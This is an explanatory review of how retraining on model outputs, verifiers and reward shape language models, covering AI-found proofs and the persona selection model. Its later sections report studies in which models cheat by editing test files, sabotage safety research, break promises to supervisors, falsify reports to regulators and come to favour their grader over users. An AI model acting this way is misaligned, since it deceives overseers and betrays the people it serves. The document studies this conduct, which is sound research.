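The model always imitates its latest data, and within four rounds the method that began in the minority becomes the more common one. The acceptance rates determine the final mix, which is the same for any starting share above zero. The starting data determine how long the model takes to reach that mix and which methods are available at all. If the minority method had begun at one in a million, it would need about 24 rounds to pass one half. With 10,000 samples per round, it would have about a 1% chance of appearing in the first round. If it didn't appear and the next model fitted those samples exactly, it could never return.

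*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) analyzes a similar process in image generation. A program offers a user several images, the user picks one, and the chosen images become training data. Training never uses the user's reward function directly, but the model's average reward still rises, and it rises faster when the rewards of its outputs vary more. Eventually the model produces only the highest-reward outputs available to the first model, in their original proportions. If users choose among very many images, t rounds of retraining give the same distribution as the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/t.

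If users choose among K images, a single round of retraining can make an image at most K times as likely. With four choices, an image that starts at one in a million needs at least ten rounds to become the usual output. Mixing real data into every round limits how far the model can drift, though filtering still raises its average reward.

### Training on verified solutions

STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) applies this loop to reasoning. The model writes solutions to problems with known answers, trains on those that reach the right answer, and repeats. This is close to reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, except that STaR discards failed attempts instead of using a negative advantage to make them less likely.

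If the model could fit its accepted solutions perfectly, one round would be enough for a fixed set of problems, because the model would then produce no failures on them for the filter to remove. In practice, a model learns from a limited number of samples, and what it learns on some problems can help it solve others, so later rounds can add solutions that it rarely or never found before.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's output contained a correct answer that a filter could select. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices and counted an answer as correct if its error was within 1%. The model's single best guess was correct 20.2% of the time. Among 50 candidates, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time. The candidate that the model rated most likely was correct only 19.2% of the time, so the model's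 own probabilities did not help in finding the better answers.

The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. For problems with two possible answers, Feng and colleagues derive a sharp threshold in the limit of unlimited data. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability p, and the verifier keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Training on what remains succeeds if correct answers outnumber wrong ones:

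(1 − p) · φ > p · ψ

Without a filter, the new model learns the truth only if the generator is right more than half the time. With a verifier that keeps 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the generator can be wrong up to two thirds of the time. If it is wrong more often than that, the new model learns the opposite of the truth. A stronger model is not always a better verifier. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries, selecting among them with Llama 3 gave worse results than selecting with Llama 2.

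*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows the process over many rounds. In its linear model, refitting without a verifier doesn't change the estimate, apart from sampling noise. A verifier pulls the estimate toward the value the verifier treats as correct. If that value is slightly wrong, the model improves at first because filtering removes noise, then levels off or gets worse as it takes on the verifier's error. A stricter verifier brings the model to the same point faster.

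Their experiments showed similar early gains followed by a plateau. An image generator started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of its output for each digit. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had trained on those same 60,000 images, so much of the improvement came indirectly from them. In a second experiment, a small language model improved at summarizing news when the researchers kept the summaries that best matched human-written ones. Without the filter, its score fluctuated around its starting value.

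In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on the same number of reward-filtered samples each round improved and then declined, while models trained on a growing number improved more steadily. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a verified subset of synthetic data outperformed models trained on the full human-written dataset. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) finds that training loops tend to fail when a model mainly reuses its own output, and tend to succeed when they include an exact checker or a less exact but stable outside reference.

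These results partly support the wider approximation claim, which counts the filter as data. When the verifier was trained on human examples, retraining moves the model toward what the verifier learned from those examples. But an exact checker for arithmetic or code encodes rules rather than a sample of human behavior, so retraining can move the model toward correct solutions that are rare in human text, provided the model sometimes writes them.

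### When a model matches the data it produces

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that influence their own data. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of the data produced when a model with parameters θ is used. The model is performatively stable if no other model fits D(θ) better, so retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

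A model that retraining no longer changes is not necessarily the best one. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and that prediction shifts the true probability to 0.7 + 0.25θ. If θ starts at 0, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and retraining sets the prediction to 0.70. This raises the true probability to 0.75, and the next retraining raises it to 0.7625. With further retraining, the prediction and the true probability approach a stable point at about 0.767, where they agree.

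| | Prediction | True probability of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| Model with the lowest error | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.170 |

The second model's prediction is off by 10 percentage points, but its average error is lower because the prediction makes the coin more predictable. Retraining never finds this model because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Retraining thus keeps the consequence-blindness of pretraining, even though the model now influences its data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an extreme case in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model.

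A stable point does not always exist. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Whatever the model predicts, a different prediction would fit the resulting outcome better, so with repeated retraining the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and continuous, the parameters stay within a closed and bounded range, and the data change gradually as the parameters change.

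Retraining needs stronger conditions to reach such a point. The loss must be smooth and curve upward everywhere, and the data must not react too strongly to the model. Retraining converges to a unique stable point when ε < γ/β, where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, β limits how fast its gradient changes, and ε measures how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not directly cover language models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights.

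Unfiltered self-training lies exactly on the boundary. Suppose a model fits only the mean of a bell curve, using squared error and unlimited samples of its own output. Moving the model's mean by 1 moves the data's mean by 1, so ε equals γ/β. Retraining returns the same mean, so every mean is stable, even a badly wrong one. Even a modest share of real data can keep repeated retraining from drifting. If 10% of each dataset is real, the error in the mean shrinks by 10% per round, and the true mean is the only stable point.

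With a filter, there can be many stable points, meaning models that retraining leaves unchanged. A model that uses only the first of the two methods above is stable because its accepted solutions contain only that method, and the same is true of a model that uses only the second. If the second method appears even slightly in the first model's output, however, filtering makes it spread, while a trace of the first method in the second model's output dies out. With a right-or-wrong filter, every model whose outputs all pass is stable, regardless of how closely those outputs resemble human text.

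Once retraining no longer changes the model, it approximates its training data almost by definition, at least if it is flexible enough to fit that data exactly. It matches the training distribution because it produced that distribution, so the match cannot be used to infer which behavior the model has converged to. Predicting that behavior requires knowing the starting model, the filter, the number of samples per round and how much outside data remains.

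## New mathematics from frontier models

Most models in the controlled experiments had at most a few billion parameters, and the tasks had known answers. In late 2026, much stronger models settled two famous open questions. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November, and an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. Both companies have released proofs but little about how they trained the models, so this section starts with an older system whose training is public.

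### AlphaProof's training loop

DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025). Its network has 3 billion parameters. It learned first from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. Reinforcement learning came next:

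1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem still gives AlphaProof something to prove or disprove.
2. The network looks at what remains to be proved, proposes next steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search like AlphaZero's follows the promising steps. Lean applies each one and returns whatever is left to prove.
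3. When Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, the network trains on it, which improves the next search.

A Lean proof can continue in unlimited ways, so the search considers only steps that the network proposes. At first, the network bases those proposals on what it learned from human proofs.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the question. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof runs the same loop on them and on the original. Learning from the variants can help it solve the original, just as the smaller mazes made the large ones learnable, but nobody has to choose the variants by hand. On a set of past Olympiad problems, this raised the share solved by about 15 percentage points compared with a long search using fixed weights, though it also used far more computing power.

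At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the competition, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary prose.

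### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its zeros, except those at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. If every power of a prime p is counted as log p, the total up to X is close to X. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error is at most about √X, ignoring logarithmic factors. When X is a trillion, √X is a million.

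Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code on November 20. The code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker accepted them.

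The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero that repeats many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 solutions. Derivatives show how many times a zero repeats, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

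In a note that thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes a substitute, which is a chain of theta lifts. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain imitates a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain have length √X.

Rubinstein later explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a non-negative whole number smaller than a million and divisible by 2²⁰ (1,048,576) must be zero.

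Alpöge contributed to this route by choosing to combine two ideas from a toy problem and identifying the right setting for them. Claude made much of the later progress. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

Mathematicians have only begun to identify what is new in the proof. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that it seemed to use "completely different ingredients" from an OpenAI model's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but still keeps the zeros a fixed distance from real part 1. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to separate new concepts from existing techniques.

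Existing techniques take up much of the claimed proof. Terence Tao's first impression was that it draws on much of the Langlands program, a large web of links between number theory and symmetric functions, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, many of them established theories that Lean's library lacked.

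The length of the code is a poor measure of how hard the proof was to find. Five days after the release, Anthropic staff and Claude rewrote it in about 76,000 lines.

### An exotic four-dimensional sphere

Mathematicians call two spaces topologically the same if one can be continuously reshaped into the other, without tearing or gluing. They are smoothly the same if this is possible without creating corners or creases in either direction. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same. OpenAI's model found counterexamples, known as exotic spheres.

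The main paper, *Exotic four-spheres detected by Khovanov homology*, constructs an infinite family of exotic four-spheres. Mathematicians often tell two spaces apart by calculating an invariant, a quantity that must agree if the spaces are the same. The paper uses an invariant based on Khovanov homology, which Mikhail Khovanov introduced in the 1990s to distinguish knots. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* explains that the model built surfaces from pairs of parallel tori with opposite orientations, and that the invariant of these surfaces distinguishes the new spaces from the standard sphere.

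OpenAI released six papers, totaling about 465 pages, and a Lean proof that at least one counterexample exists. The Lean proof uses a different argument, which fills in tori differently and counts solutions of the non-abelian monopole equations from physics. A separate build report records that Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

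*OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (72news.ru, 2026) reports that Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford found new ideas in the work and noted that it partly builds on his own. Alpöge had obtained similar results but decided not to publish them. If Claude contributed to them, two companies' models produced similar results, perhaps because both had learned from the same literature. But both companies probably also train their models against proof checkers, so the similarity does not show which part of the training mattered.

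### Recombination, search and reward

There are at least three possible explanations for such proofs. The model may have recombined published methods, run a very large search at inference time, or used strategies it learned through reward. More than one of these can be true, because recombination describes what a proof contains, while search and learned strategies describe how the model found it.

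| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination of published methods | Close matches in earlier work for each step and for the way the steps fit together | The proofs, and a draft list of published results that the Riemann proof uses |
| Large-scale search | Success drops sharply with fewer attempts, and the base model also succeeds with the same search | The proofs, but no comparison of search budgets |
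| Strategies learned through reward | The trained model succeeds where its base model fails with the same search and tools | No such comparison for these models |

Recombination has the most public evidence. Keating noted that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. Scientific American found that the crucial argument in another OpenAI proof, about how tightly balls can be packed, came from a 2016 paper, although the model presented it as its own. Claude had earlier tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and reached a lesser result, which Anthropic described as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

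Some of the published material now comes from other models. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof starts on October 6, when OpenAI announced a Stepanov-style result, and ends on November 16 with the generalized hypothesis. A proof can therefore recombine published methods even when some of them came from models.

Recombining known mathematics can also be a major discovery. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians valued problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection between old areas would meet that expectation without new tools. Even if every lemma in a proof came from an earlier paper, the plan for combining them might not have been in the training data.

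Search is harder to assess because its power depends on what can be checked at each step. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and the model finds each one with probability 1/100. Sampling complete proofs would take about 10²⁰ attempts on average. If the model could confirm each step before moving on, it would need only about 1,000 attempts at single steps. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful, so a real search falls somewhere between the two. The pass@k comparisons sampled complete answers, so they could greatly underestimate what a base model would achieve with a good search.

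According to Torres's summary, Quanta magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Understanding AI reports 706 results. Expert guidance is unlikely to explain results that came from a single prompt, but a large search still might, because one prompt can start many attempts. The number of successes is also hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model tried.

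To isolate what reward added, a developer would have to give the base model and the trained model the same tools and search budget on the same problems. If the base model succeeded about as often, reward would have added little. Even AlphaProof's published results make a narrower comparison, between further training on a problem and more search by a network already trained with reward. Outsiders can't run the full comparison on the 2026 models. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes that version as internal.

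### What a model of human mathematics could write

A new proof does not by itself refute the claim that a model approximates its training data, since almost every paragraph a language model writes is new. A model that had learned how mathematicians choose lemmas and adapt methods could, in principle, write proofs that none of them had found.

How often this happens is a stronger test of the approximation claim. Thirty-five days before Alpöge's announcement, Tao suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might not be resolved until about 2050. If experts' expectations roughly indicate what human mathematics would produce next, a model that closely approximates human mathematics should write such a proof extremely rarely. Although the finished proof would look the same, a model that found it in a few attempts would have moved far from the distribution of human mathematics, while one that needed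 an enormous search might have moved little.

An earlier result shows how a model can depart from what mathematicians believed while using familiar tools. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, mathematicians conjectured that grids gave essentially the most such pairs. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how the model built a lattice in a higher-dimensional space and projected it onto the plane. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the conjecture. But lattices and projections are standard mathematics, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon improved on the construction.

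### Discoveries without a quick check

All these results come from mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis does not generalize far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. A model that solves the hardest problems in those domains could still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

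If so, one reason could be that models learn most from reward where a program can check the answer. But checks also differ in how long they take and how much information they give. AlphaProof could use Lean to check every step, whereas a program can score a new way of training models only by training a model with it and measuring the result. That result also varies by chance, so a lucky run can look like progress. The mathematical results of 2026 cannot test this explanation, because they include no comparable attempts in fields where checks are slow or noisy.

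Some of the most valuable work in mathematics and science also lacks an easy check. Lean can verify a theorem but not whether a new definition will be fruitful. Mathematicians call this side of their work theory building, and Hindustan Times reports that it is still unclear whether AI can do it. Patel gives an example from astronomy in *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026. Copernicus's model, with the Sun at the center and the planets moving in circles, predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older one, so a reward for accurate predictions would have favored Ptolemy's model at the time.

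## Whether the character learned from text survives training for reward

Proofs are evidence of what a model can do, but the claim that a model approximates its training data also covers how it behaves. If data determines behavior, developers could make a model safe by choosing good data. Training for reward makes this harder, because it can strengthen habits that were rare in the text and that nobody chose.

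Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the assistant people talk to when they use a language model is a character the model learned from text, and that later training selects and refines this character.

### The assistant as a character

To predict how a story continues, a model has to keep track of what the people in it want and believe. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been seeking the same job for months. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues use "persona" for any character a model can simulate, whether it comes from a real person, a novel or a film about robots.

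Developers get an assistant from such a model by giving it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting it write the Assistant's lines. Pretraining doesn't settle whether this character is helpful, rude or manipulative, so the model gives each possibility some probability. Later training counts as evidence about the character. If an example trains the model to give answer y to prompt x, characters who would give that answer become more likely and the others less likely. Korbak and colleagues identified the same kind of Bayesian update in training with a KL penalty, but over texts instead of characters.

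The theory allows the Assistant to learn skills after pretraining that no character in the pretraining text had, such as using Anthropic's format for calling software tools. It also allows the Assistant to vary between conversations, since a prompt is evidence about the character too.

The main evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. *The Persona Selection Model* describes a model that was fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, a result known as emergent misalignment. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, when the United States had 38 states. The theory explains both results by what the training text implies about its writer. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a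 stranger's code is more likely than average to be malicious, and someone who uses those bird names is more likely to be living in the 19th century.

Inoculation prompting provides a sharper test. Researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The code was identical, but writing it on request is not a sign of malice. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary, describes the same pattern in Claude. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Asking for the cheating during training prevented this.

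Text that only describes a character can also change it. After training on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, a model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, even though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

### Could the theory have explained the opposite?

One reader of the post objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed well-behaved, they could have said that it had learned to play a careless programmer, since careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples insert vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, which suggests malice or sarcasm more than ignorance. The reader answered that real programmers often do such things, for instance giving every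 user full access to a file to make an error message go away.

The theory partly accounts for the point about numbers, because a rare character can become the more likely one after enough examples. Suppose careless programmers are 99 times as common as malicious ones, but a malicious one is 1.5 times as likely to write any given training example. One example barely changes the odds, but after 12 the malicious character is more likely, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Fine-tuning datasets are much larger than that. If the careless programmer is instead 1.5 times as likely to write each example, the probability of the malicious character falls toward zero. The theory therefore predicts the result only if someone first measures which character fits the examples better, so the reader was right to ask for predictions made in advance.

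The bird names and the inoculation prompts are better evidence. The reader accepted that it is harder to explain both the bird result and its opposite with the theory, and it is hard to see how the theory could have explained a failure of inoculation prompting.

### Longer training and unfamiliar characters

Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but not that it captures everything. Later training might give a model goals separate from those of any character it plays. This training already became longer and more intensive during 2025, and Anthropic asks whether the theory will hold as that continues.

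Reinforcement learning can now change a model a great deal without any improvement in how well its base model fits text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a comparison by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, of pretraining loss with a general index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
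| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 fits text best but scores well below o3, which had far more reinforcement learning. Kaplan found the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet. These results concern ability rather than character, but they show how little we can learn about a finished model from its pretraining loss.

Another reader of the persona post doubted that the character would stay recognizable under this much training. The reader cited *AI 2027*, a scenario in which training on long tasks gradually distorts an assistant that started out honest and helpful. The assistant might come to interpret "honest" as allowing convenient phrasing, or decide that being helpful outweighs being honest. Habits such as gathering resources might begin as ways to help users and later become goals in themselves.

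One author replied that some of these changes could be a worse persona replacing a better one. He then tried to restate the reader's view by comparing the Assistant to the forelimbs of mammals, which all derive from one ancestral structure but now look very different. The Assistant might similarly descend from a character in the text but no longer resemble any character there. If that happened, asking what kind of person would act this way would no longer help predict the model's behavior. A third reader thought GPT-4o might be an early case, because some of its unhealthy relationships with users may have no counterpart in the pretraining text.

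### Teaching a model what its grader wants

The best measurement of how reward changes a model's dispositions concerns reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because the model expects its grader to score them well. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that serves its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides that described what each party preferred, using the same effect by which Pangolin learned to speak German. They did not put the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences,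 so the model had no behavior to imitate.

In early trials, the researchers taught a model about one party at a time. This failed because the model drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored a certain coding style, and inferred that the leadership would want it to comply. The final method therefore sets two parties against each other:

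1. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies write code for the same tasks. If the first uses comprehensions more often than the second, the grader's preference outweighs the users'.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

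They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. For pairs without the grader, the balance changed comparatively little. Even if later versions learn more from documents in general, that alone would not explain why the change centered on the grader.

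The researchers also tested honesty, because a choice of coding style is harmless. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
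|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did. Before it read any of the documents, it broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so by default it behaved much as if finishing was what counted. The gap widened in a similar way on a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

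In one transcript the researchers selected, the late version recalled the leadership's rule against broken commitments, reasoned that the grader would only run the unit tests, made the promise and broke it. But such explicit reasoning poorly reflects the overall trend. On tests designed to provoke it, the early and late versions both reasoned openly about the grader in about 30% of transcripts.

Models trained to exploit flawed tests showed the effect even more clearly. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with rewards for passing unit tests, and the model learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never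 mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something broader than one specific exploit.

The rise in o3 was observed in one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. It was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main sets of tasks. The results also don't show where the disposition came from. Human text includes many students who write whatever the examiner wants to read, so reward may have selected a character the model had already learned from text, much as it selected strategies in the arithmetic experiments. If so, the persona theory still describes the trained model, but the developers' data did not determine which character they got.

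### Why varied training can favor reward-seeking

A model can earn high reward without thinking about reward, for example by learning the right trick for each environment. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a simple mathematical model to study when training would favor reward-seeking instead. It separates rollouts in which the model reasons about reward from those in which it doesn't. In each environment, both approaches start with some success rate, improve with practice, and can eventually succeed every time.

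In a single environment, reward-seeking prevails over the local trick if it starts out more successful and the trick is slow to catch up. Reward-seeking can also prevail from an equal start if it improves much faster. With many environments, the outcome depends mostly on how much of what the model learns about each strategy in one environment carries over to the others.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in one attempt in 1,000. In an unfamiliar environment, these attempts succeed 60% of the time, and its other attempts succeed 30% of the time. Each round of training keeps the successes and refits the model to them, so the first round doubles the odds that the model reasons about the grader. In that round the model also learns the local trick, which brings its other attempts up to 60%, so further rounds in the same environment change nothing. Finally, suppose that the habit of thinking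 about the grader carries over fully to new environments, while each trick works in only one. A budget of 20 rounds then gives:

| Environments | Rounds in each | Attempts that reason about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2 | 51% |
| 20 | 1 | 99.9% |

The amount of training is the same in every row. A lower starting probability only delays the result. Starting from one in a million, the share reaches 51% after 20 environments and 99.9% after 30. If the habit carried over weakly, so that each environment raised the odds elsewhere by 7% instead of doubling them, a model starting at one in 1,000 would need about 100 environments to pass 50%.

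The example assumes unlimited samples, but a strategy that the model never samples cannot spread. The simulations in *Physics of RL* are more detailed, with environments that differ in similarity and difficulty. They also show that a rarer strategy needs more environments. In these simulations, a greater variety of environments increases reward-seeking if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the local skills do.

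*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* borrows a general version of this reasoning from evolutionary biology.

 This 2026 paper uses the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely it goes along with success. For a round of filtering like the one above, it reads:

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

In the first round of the example, the covariance is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.3 and the average reward is about 0.3, so the share roughly doubles, rising by about 0.001. The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the success. When the researchers trained a small policy with GRPO, traits that correlated with reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer, as the equation predicted.

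Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) breaks such changes down into separate, measurable training pressures. The aim is to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause.

However, reward-seeking is not the only strategy that works across environments. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with graders. Another thought the analysis should account for the effort of reasoning about the grader, which is not worth it if the model must learn the local skill anyway. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking has no special advantage over several other motivations that would earn equally high reward.

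### What the starting model contributes

Redwood Research's *the behavioral selection model* predicts a trained model's motivations from how well each motivation leads to behavior that training reinforces and how likely it was to begin with. When two motivations earn the same reward, the prediction depends on their initial likelihoods, which developers can influence through data.

Suppose a model is 99 times as likely to aim at what the user wants as at what the grader rewards. If the grader always rewards what the user wants, both aims succeed equally often, and filtering leaves the ratio at 99 to 1. But suppose the grader wrongly rejects what the user wants in 5% of tasks, while a model that aims at what the grader rewards always passes. Each round of filtering and training then multiplies the odds of aiming at the grader's reward by 1/0.95, and after 90 rounds that aim is the more common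 one. In this example, starting from good data delays the shift, but preventing it requires a better grader.

Inoculation prompting can also help. The prompt permits the model to exploit a flawed test, so a model that follows instructions earns the reward too, and training no longer favors a reward-seeking model over it.

A good starting point has a further advantage because reward can reinforce only what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this point to motivations, which it treats as features that shape many outputs at once. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies how a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning affects the result, including cases where tendencies that start out stronger gain the most. *Physics of RL* describes the same effect. If the model ignores the grader in 999 of every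 1,000 attempts, the skills it uses in those attempts get nearly all the practice.

This evidence is theoretical, but experiments with alignment data also find broad effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though advising someone is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as the persona theory would predict. Training directly on cases like those in the test had a narrower effect, raising the test score without improving separate audits.

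OpenAI used reward itself to improve a model's behavior broadly. It wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty, humility and openness to correction under pressure, then mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking, and later harmful fine-tuning weakened the good traits less than usual. Training for reward therefore need not weaken the character that developers want. But a reward-seeking model that recognized the benchmarks as tests would also do well on them, so the scores can't establish whether OpenAI's model has these traits or only seeks reward.

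Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona theory, wrote in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### What optimists and critics expect

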